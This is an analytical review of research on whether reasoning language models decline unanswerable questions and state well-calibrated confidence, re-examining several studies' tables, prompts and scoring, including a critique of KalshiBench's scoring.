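Some questions have no definite answer, however much the model knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 35,000 of them from 20 datasets. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog when the owner states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. A good response would point out what is missing or otherwise avoid a definite answer.

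AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, with the chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even in maths and science. Their thinking traces often expressed uncertainty, but their final answers were still definite. A small Llama model judged whether each response counted as abstaining. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but it was checked only on chat models' responses, so its accuracy on reasoning models is less certain.

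Reinforcement learning can cause this by itself. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable maths problems before reinforcement fine-tuning and 8% afterwards. Refusal rates also fell for the other three models tested. These drops are unsurprising if training rewards only correct answers, because a model can then earn a reward by guessing but not by declining.

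Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, repeated the comparison with six pairs of chat and reasoning models, using a prompt that warned that information might be missing. The reasoning models were better at answering than at abstaining, while in four of the six pairs the chat model was better at abstaining. Part of that contrast may reflect the reasoning models' better answers. Poor abstention isn't an unavoidable result of reasoning, because the researchers improved it by 14.7% on average when they changed the reward to penalise a model for continuing to reason after it had worked out whether information was missing.

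*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can internally detect that a problem has no solution without stating this in their answers.

Switching thinking on in a hybrid model has less consistent effects. Zhao and colleagues tested six models on SimpleQA with little or no thinking and then with a modest amount. They told four of them to say "I don't know" unless they were sure, but not GPT-5 mini or Claude Sonnet 4, which declined over 80% of questions when given that instruction. These figures follow from the shares of right and wrong answers that they report:

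| Model | Questions declined | Accuracy when attempted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% → 44% | 45% → 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% → 28% | 38% → 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3% → 37% | 15% → 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% → 67% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 47% → 64% | 8% → 9% |

With thinking on, three models declined fewer questions and three declined more. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted many more questions at about the same accuracy, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. GPT-5 attempted somewhat more and became much more accurate. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini also declined more SimpleQA questions than OpenAI's chat models, unlike the open-weight reasoning models. *TRAPSBench* attributes its similarly mixed results on video questions to differences in how developers trained the models to reason.

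A model that abstains less often doesn't necessarily state its confidence less accurately, because it can give an answer and state 5% confidence in it. AbstentionBench and the studies that followed it didn't measure stated confidence, so they can't show whether reasoning models stated lower confidence on the questions they should have declined.

### Medical questions

Medicine is the professional field with the most relevant evidence. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100 in response to a separate prompt.

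| Model | Accuracy | Mean ECE across specialties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

GPT-4o, the only model in the test that is clearly a chat model, had the highest ECE. Accuracy can't fully explain this, because GPT-5-nano was slightly less accurate but better calibrated. However, GPT-4o is also the oldest of the six models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest ECE, was probably not using extended thinking, because the researchers kept the default settings.

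Calibration varied at least as much by specialty as by model. Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where accuracy was lowest. With only 100 questions per specialty, chance gaps between confidence and accuracy within the bins inflate each ECE somewhat, so small differences between specialties or models may be due to chance.

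Two other medical studies switched thinking on and off but didn't ask the models to state their confidence. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that thinking made Qwen slightly more accurate and slightly less likely to abstain on two sets of medical questions. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), models received evidence about a patient in stages and could wait for more before giving a diagnosis. With thinking on, seven models gave their diagnosis too early in 94.1% to 99.7% of cases, more often than with thinking off. Both results suggest thinking can make a model more willing to commit to an answer. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of stated confidence with thinking on and off in medicine, law or long-form answers.

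## How much depends on the way confidence is asked for?

The way confidence is asked for matters a lot. Changing the prompt can erase a reasoning model's advantage over chat models in expected calibration error (ECE), and sometimes reverse it. The prompt seems to have less effect on the models' ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, although few studies measure this with more than one prompt.

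Researchers who ask a model for a confidence number have to decide what the number refers to, what scale the model uses, and when and how many times to ask. Even the first choice can go wrong, as it probably did in a study that reported that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

### The probability of what?

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a test of 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade on future events. All the questions resolved after 1 October 2025, later than the training data of the five models tested, so no model could have memorised the outcomes. According to Nel, GPT-5.2 (at its "XHigh" setting), Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2 used extended reasoning. The other two models were Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

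The models were about equally accurate, getting 64% to 69% of their answers right. But GPT-5.2 had an expected calibration error of 0.395, compared with 0.120 for Claude and 0.28 to 0.30 for the others. Nel concludes that extended reasoning worsens calibration, perhaps because a longer argument reinforces the model's first guess.

The paper's tables suggest another explanation. The prompt asked the model to answer "yes" or "no", then to state its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". A model that gives an event a 10% chance should therefore answer "no" and state 10. But the prompt's last line told the model to be calibrated, so that it would be correct about 70% of the time when it was 70% confident. That line describes confidence in the model's own answer, and a model that followed it would answer "no" and state 90 for the same event.

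GPT-5.2 seems to have done that. It answered "no" to 231 questions but stated 50 or more on 299 of the 300. If those numbers were the chance of each event happening, it gave at least an even chance to at least 230 events that it predicted wouldn't happen. On those questions, the number was much more likely its confidence in "no".

Nel scored every number as a probability of "yes". If GPT-5.2 answered "no", stated 90 and was right, the scoring treated this as a 90% forecast of "yes" and added 0.81 to the Brier total, when it should have added 0.01. The paper's "accuracy" at each confidence level is also the share of those questions that resolved "yes", rather than the share answered correctly. For GPT-5.2, these figures average 40.3%, the share of all 300 questions that resolved "yes", although 65.3% of its answers were right. Its ECE of 0.395 is its average stated confidence, 79.8%, minus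 40.3%.

The paper's figures for mean confidence avoid this problem. They match the confidence-level data only if Nel used the higher of the stated number and 100 minus that number. "No, 10" and "no, 90" then both count as 90% confidence, so it doesn't matter how the model interpreted the prompt. The table compares these figures with accuracy. Its last column counts the "no" answers that came with a number of 50 or more. These counts are minimums because the paper doesn't give individual responses.

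| Model | Answers right | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap | Published ECE | "No" answers with 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 points | 0.120 | 14 of 191 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 points | 0.284 | 161 of 204 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 points | 0.298 | 141 of 211 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 points | 0.395 | 230 of 231 |
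| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 points | 0.297 | 108 of 228 |

GPT-5.2's overconfidence gap is about 15 points, close to Qwen3's 16, so it no longer stands out. Claude, which had the lowest published ECE, nearly always gave the probability of "yes" as instructed, while GPT-5.2 almost never did. The published ranking therefore partly measures how consistently each model followed that instruction.

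The paper also gives two conflicting results for the answers on which GPT-5.2 stated more than 90% confidence. In one table, it was right only 33.7% of the time. In another, it was wrong 27.7% of the time, or right about 72%. The second figure fits the idea that GPT-5.2 was rating its own answers. It would still be quite overconfident, since its average confidence on those questions was 96%.

Nel's broader finding that all five models are overconfident still holds after this correction. The three models with extended reasoning also have larger gaps than the other two, and the five models' accuracy is too similar to explain the difference. So Nel could still be right about reasoning. But the five models come from five companies, and the study didn't test GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models.

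In the discussion, Nel mentions sensitivity to wording as a general limitation but doesn't consider that models may have read the prompt differently. Nel posted the paper on 17 December 2025 and hadn't revised it by January 2026. The questions and code are public, so anyone could rerun the test with a clearer prompt.

### Number, phrase or labelled range

The confidence scale also affects the result. Yoon and colleagues repeated their two factual tests, first using only the phrases from their ten labelled ranges and then using only a probability. The table gives ECE for three pairs of models, with the chat model first. It leaves out Qwen3 because the main result reported for Qwen3 with thinking on may belong to another model.

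| Models and question set | Labelled range | Phrase only | Bare probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.099 → 0.059 | 0.195 → 0.184 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1, TriviaQA | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.077 → 0.080 | 0.103 → 0.080 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct → EXAONE-Deep, TriviaQA | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.116 → 0.108 | 0.163 → 0.133 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen, NonambigQA | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.259 → 0.219 | 0.374 → 0.380 |
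| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1, NonambigQA | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.222 → 0.143 | 0.217 → 0.306 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct → EXAONE-Deep, NonambigQA | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.295 → 0.302 | 0.357 → 0.330 |

The reasoning models' average advantage in ECE is 0.05 with labelled ranges, 0.03 with phrases and zero with a bare probability. Yoon and colleagues write that the reasoning models did better on every measure when they used phrases alone, but the table shows two small exceptions.

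The pattern is different for discrimination, where the reasoning models' average advantage in AUROC is larger with a bare probability (0.10) than with ranges or phrases (0.04). All three reasoning models had a higher AUROC with a bare probability than with ranges on both question sets. For example, EXAONE-Deep's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.763 with ranges to 0.841 with a bare probability.

Yoon and colleagues consider asking for a bare probability a poor method, because calibration mostly got worse for both kinds of model. But overconfidence is easier to correct than poor ranking, so a bare probability may be the more useful format for these reasoning models despite its higher ECE.

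Labelled ranges also hide some overconfidence, because the top label counts as 95% and a model can't state 100%. When the labels were removed, the reasoning models' ECE rose by 0.09 on average, and this cap can account for at most 0.05 of that. The rest may arise because seeing the whole scale, with phrases like "Less than even" for the lower values, leads a model to use more of it.

Changing only the notation makes little difference. Zeng and colleagues compared percentages with probabilities between 0 and 1 for eight models on six tests. ECE changed by 0.02 on average, and by more than 0.04 in only four of the 48 comparisons.

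### How two confidence levels can raise AUROC

A model may not use all the levels a confidence scale offers. In Yoon and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, the chat models tended to state 95% when their answer was among the options and 85% when it wasn't. This habit can give a badly calibrated model a respectable AUROC.

Suppose a chat model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. On 80 of them it finds its answer among the options and states 95% confidence, and 56 of those answers are right. On the other 20 it states 85%, and only 4 are right. Its ECE is 0.33, which is very poor. But its AUROC is 0.67, because the right answer has the higher confidence in 896 of the 2,400 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the 1,408 ties each count as half.

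Suppose a reasoning model also gets 60 right. It states 70% on half the questions and gets 35 of them right, and it states 50% on the other half and gets 25 right. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is only 0.60. For AUROC, the chat model's small drop from 95% to 85% counts as much as a drop from 95% to 5%.

The chat model's two confidence levels help its score because they separate more reliable answers from less reliable ones. Yoon and colleagues suggest that using only two levels is an advantage in itself, but a tie earns the same credit that ordering the tied answers at random would earn on average. Using fewer levels therefore raises the expected score only if the extra levels would have ranked answers worse than chance.

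The same thing can happen without multiple-choice options. When the researchers removed hedging phrases from R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning on TriviaQA, the model stated a confidence of either 95% or 65% almost every time. Its ECE worsened from 0.042 to 0.109, but its AUROC improved from 0.782 to 0.837, because its answers at 95% were mostly right and those at 65% were mostly wrong.

### In the same turn or a second one

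Some reasoning models need more than an instruction to make them reason about their confidence. Yoon and colleagues' prompt asked models to do this, but R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1 rarely did. The researchers read 100 R1-Distill-Qwen traces and found explicit reasoning about confidence in only four.

They therefore forced these three models to do it. They let each model finish its reasoning, replaced the marker that ends the thinking trace with a sentence that began "Okay, now let's assess my overall thinking process", and had the model continue. This works with open-weight models, but users of a closed model usually can't edit its thinking trace.

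To measure the effect of the extra step, the researchers removed it from R1-Distill-Qwen. On TriviaQA, the model's ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.063, still half that of Qwen2.5-Instruct, the matching chat model. Its AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.763 on TriviaQA, slightly below the chat model's 0.769, and from 0.749 to 0.718 on NonambigQA, also just below the chat model. Without the extra step, R1-Distill-Qwen is therefore still better calibrated than the chat model but loses its small lead in discrimination.

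The forced step gave the reasoning models a second round of generation, so Yoon and colleagues also gave the chat models a second turn to consider their confidence. The extra turn didn't help much. On TriviaQA, ECE rose from 0.084 to 0.150 for GLM-4 and changed little for the other three models, while AUROC fell for all but Qwen3 with thinking off.

Asking for confidence in a second turn had larger effects in Zeng and colleagues' test, on SimpleQA and other benchmarks. Each cell below gives ECE when the model stated its confidence with its answer, then ECE when it stated its confidence in the second turn.

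| Test | Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.752 → 0.289 | 0.240 → 0.193 | 0.570 → 0.502 | 0.136 → 0.167 |
| GPQA | 0.411 → 0.382 | 0.217 → 0.189 | 0.354 → 0.379 | 0.082 → 0.119 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.446 → 0.382 | 0.352 → 0.370 | 0.427 → 0.413 | 0.160 → 0.265 |
| LiveBench | 0.472 → 0.473 | 0.152 → 0.100 | 0.389 → 0.309 | 0.081 → 0.077 |
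| SimpleQA | 0.623 → 0.506 | 0.702 → 0.725 | 0.515 → 0.500 | 0.324 → 0.551 |
| FreshQA | 0.438 → 0.389 | 0.483 → 0.439 | 0.356 → 0.338 | 0.301 → 0.324 |

On AIME, the second turn cut the difference between the two 32B models from 0.51 to 0.10. If Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy stayed near 10%, its mean confidence must have dropped from about 85% to under 40%. The chat model apparently had some information that its competition maths answers were poor, but its stated confidence reflected this only when the researchers asked for it separately. On SuperGPQA, the difference between the two models almost disappeared.

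Asking for confidence in a second turn usually improved DeepSeek-V3's calibration slightly and usually worsened R1's. R1 stayed better calibrated than V3 on every test except SimpleQA, where V3 did better. R1's calibration may have worsened because chat software often drops a reasoning model's earlier thinking trace when a new turn begins, so R1 may have had to judge its answer without the reasoning behind it.

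The benefit of reinforcement learning also depends on the prompt. Zeng and colleagues write that models trained this way were consistently the best calibrated on reasoning tests with all three prompts. But when the prompt asked for confidence in a second turn, DeepCoder-14B had a slightly higher ECE on all four of those tests than R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model its developers started from. The paper gives only ECE for the alternative prompts, so it doesn't show whether a second turn improved discrimination or just lowered the models' stated confidence.

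### Several guesses and other prompt styles

Yoon and colleagues tried two more ways to help the chat models. In the first, they asked for four candidate answers, each with its own confidence, and kept the answer with the highest confidence. In the second, they had the model divide its reasoning into four steps and assess its confidence after each one.

Asking for several guesses usually improved ranking on TriviaQA but made calibration worse. GLM-4's AUROC rose from 0.675 to 0.737, while its ECE rose from 0.084 to 0.139 and its accuracy fell from 81.4% to 76.4%. For the chat models built without a thinking mode, the stepwise prompt usually lowered ECE a little but also lowered AUROC.

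Even with these prompts, reasoning models almost always beat chat models. The researchers conclude that they do so consistently, but there are exceptions. On NonambigQA, EXAONE-3.5-Instruct with the stepwise prompt had an ECE of 0.269, better than EXAONE-Deep's 0.288. When asked for several guesses, the chat model also had a slightly higher AUROC on TriviaQA (0.771 against 0.763). No single prompt made the chat model better on both measures.

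The prompt style made much less difference in a study of reasoning models alone. Mei and colleagues tried the basic request, the request for five guesses, an instruction to think step by step, and an instruction to give a confidence for each step. Averaged over the models, ECE and accuracy hardly changed between prompts. The researchers think this is because instructions to reason help chat models by making them reason, which reasoning models already do. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet became less accurate and less well calibrated when it had to give five guesses.

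Reasoning models may still be sensitive to how they are prompted. All four styles ask for a number from 0 to 100 along with the answer, so they don't test the effect of using a different scale or asking at a different time. An average over four models can also hide changes in opposite directions, and some models react strongly to small differences in wording, as o3 did when Scale AI also asked it to explain its confidence.

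### A second copy that looks for flaws

A model may judge an answer more accurately if it didn't give that answer itself. Mei and colleagues tested this by giving a model's answer and reasoning to another copy of the model that had no memory of the first conversation. The copy had to state its confidence in the original answer without proposing a new one.

The instructions came in three versions. The mildest asked the second copy to think about the reasoning and state its confidence. A stricter version told it to identify the flaws in the reasoning. The strictest also hid the first copy's stated confidence, so the second copy couldn't just repeat it.

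Mei and colleagues ran the test on StrategyQA, GPQA and SimpleQA, the three hardest of their five datasets. On average, the mild instruction slightly raised ECE, while the two stricter ones lowered it. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 improved, especially on SimpleQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got worse on StrategyQA and SimpleQA and became more confident, with nearly twice as many of its ratings between 90% and 95%. The researchers can't explain this but suggest it may be due to details of how the closed model works.

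The improvement may not mean that the models got better at finding their mistakes. An instruction to identify "the flaws" implies that there are some, so it could lower a model's confidence in every answer, right or wrong. That alone would lower ECE for any overconfident model. Consistent with this, the strictest instruction slightly raised ECE on StrategyQA, where the models were more accurate and less overconfident. AUROC would show whether the second copy lowered its confidence more for wrong answers, but the researchers measured only calibration error.

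The full thinking trace of o3-mini is hidden, so the researchers asked it, like other models that don't expose their traces, to include its reasoning in the response. The second copy of o3-mini therefore judged an explanation written for the reader, which may leave out doubts and abandoned attempts that were in the original trace.

### Token probabilities after reasoning

An early result that seems to show that reasoning makes models overconfident is based on token probabilities rather than stated confidence. In January 2025, Fu, Conde and colleagues, in *Multiple Choice Questions*, compared direct answers with step-by-step answers from seven chat models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, on over 15,000 MMLU questions. They took the token probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence.

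Every model gave its chosen option a higher probability after reasoning, and the increase was larger for wrong answers. ECE rose for five of the seven models (from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B). It fell for GPT-4o (from 0.13 to 0.11) and GPT-4o-mini (from 0.21 to 0.18), whose accuracy also improved. ECE rose for all seven models when the analysis included only questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning.

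Their explanation is that each new token depends on the text before it. Once a model has written three steps of argument for option b, "b" is a very likely next token, even if the argument is wrong. After reasoning, the token probability therefore largely measures how well the answer fits the argument.

Stated confidence doesn't have to match token probability. A model can choose "b" with a token probability of 99% and then write that it is 60% sure, because one of its reasoning steps was a guess. Fu and colleagues' results can't show whether models do this. All seven models they tested were also chat models that reasoned only because the prompt told them to, so the study isn't evidence about models trained to reason.

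### Before or after thinking

A model can state its confidence before it starts thinking or after it has an answer. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, point out that these two numbers estimate different things. If *x* is the question, *z* the thinking trace and *ŷ* the answer, then

$$p_{\text{before}} = P(\text{right} \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(\text{right} \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

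The confidence a model states before thinking should match its chance of solving the question, averaged over all the attempts it might make. The confidence it states after thinking should match the chance that this particular answer is right. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, it should ideally state 60% before each attempt. Afterwards, it should ideally state close to 100% for the six successes and close to zero for the four failures.

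Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to state their confidence both before and after solving the problem in each response. In one example, the 7B model had to work out how many people each flu patient infected, given that 196 people were infected after two rounds. It stated 80% confidence beforehand. It then set up the wrong equation and got about 13.5, although the question asked for a whole number. It guessed 14, which was wrong, and lowered its confidence to 30%.

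The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the models' mean confidence in right answers and in wrong ones, before and after thinking. BigMathDigits is a set of maths problems with numerical answers.

| Question set | 7B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 15.9 → 29.0 | 2.4 → 22.2 |
| GPQA | 1.8 → 5.8 | 0.2 → 14.4 |
| TriviaQA | 12.7 → 27.3 | 1.4 → 27.2 |
| SimpleQA | 5.7 → 12.9 | 0.2 → 9.1 |

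The difference grew in all eight cases. Before thinking, the 30B model was about as confident on questions it would get wrong as on those it would get right. This may be partly because the 30B model had only 100 steps of practice on the first number alone, while the 7B model had 400.

But overall confidence didn't always become more accurate. On TriviaQA, the 30B model got 57% right, and its mean confidence fell from about 89% to 68%, a clear improvement. The 7B model got 63% right, but its mean confidence rose from about 59% to 71%, so it went from slightly underconfident to somewhat overconfident.

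Finlay and colleagues trained the models to state their confidence both before and after thinking, so their results don't show what an ordinary reasoning model would do. A chat model that answers immediately has little more than the question to go on, so its stated confidence is close to a before-thinking estimate, while a reasoning model usually states its confidence after thinking. This difference in timing may explain some of the difference in their results. Asking the reasoning model for its confidence before it thinks as well would show how much.

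## What does thinking do to stated confidence, and does more of it help?

Letting a model think before it answers usually makes its stated confidence more accurate, at least in the open-weight models that researchers have examined closely. Making a reasoning model think longer has no reliable effect. Extra thinking tends to help on problems where it produces more right answers, but on questions of fact it can make the model more confident without making its answers much more accurate.

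Most of the evidence that thinking itself causes the improvement comes from Yoon and colleagues. They compared finished models, and also cut and edited the thinking traces to measure how the stated confidence changed.

### How confidence changes during a trace

For this test, Yoon and colleagues used the factual questions in TriviaQA and NonambigQA. They cut off the reasoning in each response at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100% of its tokens. At each cut, they made the model answer immediately and recorded its answer and confidence.

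When asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500, R1-Distill-Qwen correctly answered Cleisthenes wherever the researchers cut the trace. Its confidence rose when the trace included the fact that Cleisthenes had created the council, fell when Pericles came up as a possible answer, and rose again when Pericles was ruled out. It was highest near the end, after a last check.

Across all questions, the reasoning models' calibration improved fairly steadily as their traces went on. The chat models showed no such trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best with no reasoning at all. The researchers fitted a straight line to each score. For three of the four model pairs, the table multiplies the slopes by ten to estimate the change on TriviaQA from the start of the reasoning to the end. This assumes that each slope is the change per tenth of the trace, which fits the accuracy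 figures the paper gives separately for R1-Distill-Qwen.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (chat) | no change | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | +3 points | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| GLM-4 (chat) | +7 points | −0.03 | no change |
| GLM-Z1 | +9 points | −0.16 | +0.26 |
| Qwen3, thinking off | +3 points | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3, thinking on | +4 points | −0.05 | +0.05 |

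Part of the fall in ECE comes from higher accuracy. GLM-Z1's accuracy rose by about nine points as it reasoned, which could explain more than half of its fall in ECE. Yoon and colleagues had chosen factual questions because they expected accuracy to stay about the same wherever they cut the trace. Accuracy is a weaker explanation for the rise in AUROC, because GLM-4's accuracy rose by seven points during its reasoning, but its confidence became no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

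Most of the reasoning models' trends were statistically significant, although Qwen3's fall in ECE was not. These tests probably overstate the significance, because the eleven points on each line come from the same questions and overlapping text.

Token probabilities also don't always become more informative as a model reasons. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked the probability that Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a vision-language model, gave to its eventual answer as it reasoned about maths problems with pictures. The probability grew at about the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong.

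### Removing parts of the trace

Yoon and colleagues next tested which parts of a trace matter. They had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill-Qwen's traces, then gave the edited traces back to R1-Distill-Qwen, which stated an answer and its confidence. One edit removed phrases of doubt, such as "I think" and "maybe". Another removed every alternative and change of direction, leaving only the text that supported the final answer.

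The edited traces also lacked the extra step in which the researchers made the model assess its confidence, so the fair comparison is with an unedited trace without that step, shown in the second row below. Mean confidence is again estimated as accuracy plus ECE.

| Trace | TriviaQA ECE / AUROC | NonambigQA ECE / AUROC | Estimated mean confidence, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, with the confidence step | 0.042 / 0.782 | 0.195 / 0.749 | 69% |
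| No confidence step | 0.063 / 0.763 | 0.187 / 0.718 | 68% |
| No confidence step or phrases of doubt | 0.109 / 0.837 | 0.262 / 0.784 | 76% |
| No confidence step, alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 / 0.734 | 0.341 / 0.728 | 84% |
| No trace at all | 0.150 / 0.689 | 0.359 / 0.618 | 82% |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning trace raised expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA from 0.063 to 0.161, about as high as with no trace. Removing the step where the model reasons about its confidence had little effect. Yoon and colleagues conclude that a reasoning model's calibration comes mainly from how it thinks about the question, and much less from explicit reasoning about its own confidence.

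They also write that all three of their measures got worse when they removed the alternatives. That is true compared with the complete trace, but compared with the second row, AUROC fell slightly on TriviaQA and rose slightly on NonambigQA, and both changes are small enough to be chance. Removing the alternatives made the model more confident but not clearly worse at ranking its answers. Ranking got much worse when the model had no trace at all. So even one-sided reasoning seems to help a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones, while the alternatives and doubts mainly keep its confidence down.

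The edit that removed alternatives also removed the phrases of doubt and most of the length. The paper prints one example, about which country awards the Order of the Elephant. The original trace runs to several paragraphs, considers Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway, and gives its confidence as "fairly confident" but not 100% sure. The pruned version is a few short sentences that link the order to Denmark and express no doubt. Removing the phrases of doubt alone produced about half of the rise in ECE on both question sets, so the alternatives may account for only the other half.

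It is also unsurprising that a model becomes more confident when someone deletes the evidence against its answer, because a careful person who read only the pruned trace would too. But the experiment shows that the text of the trace affects the stated confidence, which a comparison of finished models can't show. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar effect by suppressing particular phrases in the reasoning, which changed models' confidence estimates. The phrases linked to lower confidence included ones about checking the work and making a mistake.

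The exact figures are less certain because the model would not have written the edited traces itself. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) asked a model to state its confidence in partial solutions and found that the model gave the same trace different numbers in different contexts, so a model may respond unusually to a trace that someone has cut or rewritten. GPT-4.1 could also probably answer many of the questions itself, and its edits could have revealed some of the answers, which might help explain why AUROC rose so much when GPT-4.1 removed the phrases of doubt.

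### Three examples of slow thinking

If the style of reasoning is what matters, a chat model should benefit from copying it. Yoon and colleagues prompted the chat models with three example reasoning traces that R1-Distill-Qwen had written for other TriviaQA questions.

The paper compares the results with a prompt that asked for the answer in one turn and the confidence in the next. That prompt had made GLM-4 worse, so the comparison makes the examples look more helpful than they are. The table also includes the single-turn prompt for this reason. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

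| Chat model and question set | Single turn | Two turns | With three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.129 / 0.769 | 0.135 / 0.714 | 0.091 / 0.784 |
| GLM-4, TriviaQA | 0.084 / 0.675 | 0.150 / 0.631 | 0.029 / 0.796 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.130 / 0.749 | 0.118 / 0.712 | 0.096 / 0.798 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, NonambigQA | 0.297 / 0.720 | 0.309 / 0.658 | 0.269 / 0.696 |
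| GLM-4, NonambigQA | 0.246 / 0.643 | 0.338 / 0.573 | 0.126 / 0.715 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct, NonambigQA | 0.302 / 0.721 | 0.326 / 0.670 | 0.279 / 0.759 |

The examples still gave better scores than the single-turn prompt in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was Qwen2.5-Instruct's AUROC on NonambigQA. With the examples, GLM-4 had the same ECE on TriviaQA as GLM-Z1, its reasoning counterpart, and a much lower ECE on NonambigQA (0.126 against 0.209). EXAONE-3.5-Instruct also had a slightly lower ECE than EXAONE-Deep. But Qwen2.5-Instruct closed less than half of its gap to R1-Distill-Qwen on TriviaQA.

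This is probably the most persuasive of the trace experiments, since nobody edited the reasoning and the models' parameters didn't change. A chat model's training apparently doesn't prevent it from stating its confidence well. But the paper has no control prompt with three examples of ordinary short reasoning, and any worked examples might have helped somewhat. The models could also have copied a cautious tone from the traces, although that would lower confidence in every answer and wouldn't by itself explain why AUROC rose.

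The benefit doesn't extend to every way of measuring confidence. Althoubi sampled several answers from Qwen3 with thinking on and with it off, and found that agreement between the samples separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better with thinking off. For the 8B model, AUROC was 0.952 with thinking off and 0.918 with it on for one group of benchmarks, and 0.869 and 0.805 for the other. The result is not very firm, because thinking off did better on only three of the five individual benchmarks.

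### Which habits go with right answers?

Reasoning models consider alternatives and correct themselves much more often than chat models. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* used GPT-4o to label the behaviours in 15,282 traces from 15 small open-weight models, some of which worked with images. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21% to 55% of the reasoning models' responses, depending on the benchmark, and in 3% to 15% of the other models' responses. The gaps were similar for testing alternatives and for voicing uncertainty.

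When Qwen3-4B attempted the same maths problem eight times with thinking on, its accuracy was 27 percentage points higher in the attempts where it corrected itself than in those where it didn't. For a model trained only to follow instructions, the difference was 8 points.

Whether the thinking model voiced uncertainty had almost no relation to which of its attempts at a question succeeded. The study counts this against voicing uncertainty, but the evidence is more favourable if those phrases are treated as a sign of confidence. Across different questions, the text-only models were right about 14 percentage points less often when they voiced uncertainty, which is the direction a useful warning should show. Phrases of doubt therefore seem to carry some information about which questions are hard, but very little about which attempts at a question have failed. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding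 that removing such phrases made R1-Distill-Qwen more overconfident but didn't harm its ranking of answers by confidence.

The label "confidence calibration" is harder to interpret. The text-only models were right 99.6% of the time when GPT-4o applied it and 20.0% when it did not. But GPT-4o had the correct answer when it judged each trace, which made it easy to call a firm argument for a wrong answer overconfident. Much of the gap may therefore be hindsight. The study also didn't have the models state their confidence as a number, so it can't show whether self-correction improves stated confidence.

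### Longer traces on harder questions

Zeng and colleagues sorted responses to the science questions in GPQA and SuperGPQA by the length of their reasoning. Longer reasoning went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially in DeepSeek-R1.

ECE stayed fairly flat for traces of up to 10,000 tokens. For an overconfident model, a flat ECE means confidence fell about as fast as accuracy, as it should on harder questions. Above 10,000 tokens, ECE rose modestly in the smaller models, which means their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy. R1's ECE didn't rise this way, probably because its confidence dropped more sharply.

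Models think longer on hard questions, and they get hard questions wrong more often however long they think. These results therefore don't show that thinking longer makes a model less accurate or less confident. To measure the effect of length, researchers have to vary the amount of thinking on the same questions.

### Raising the effort level

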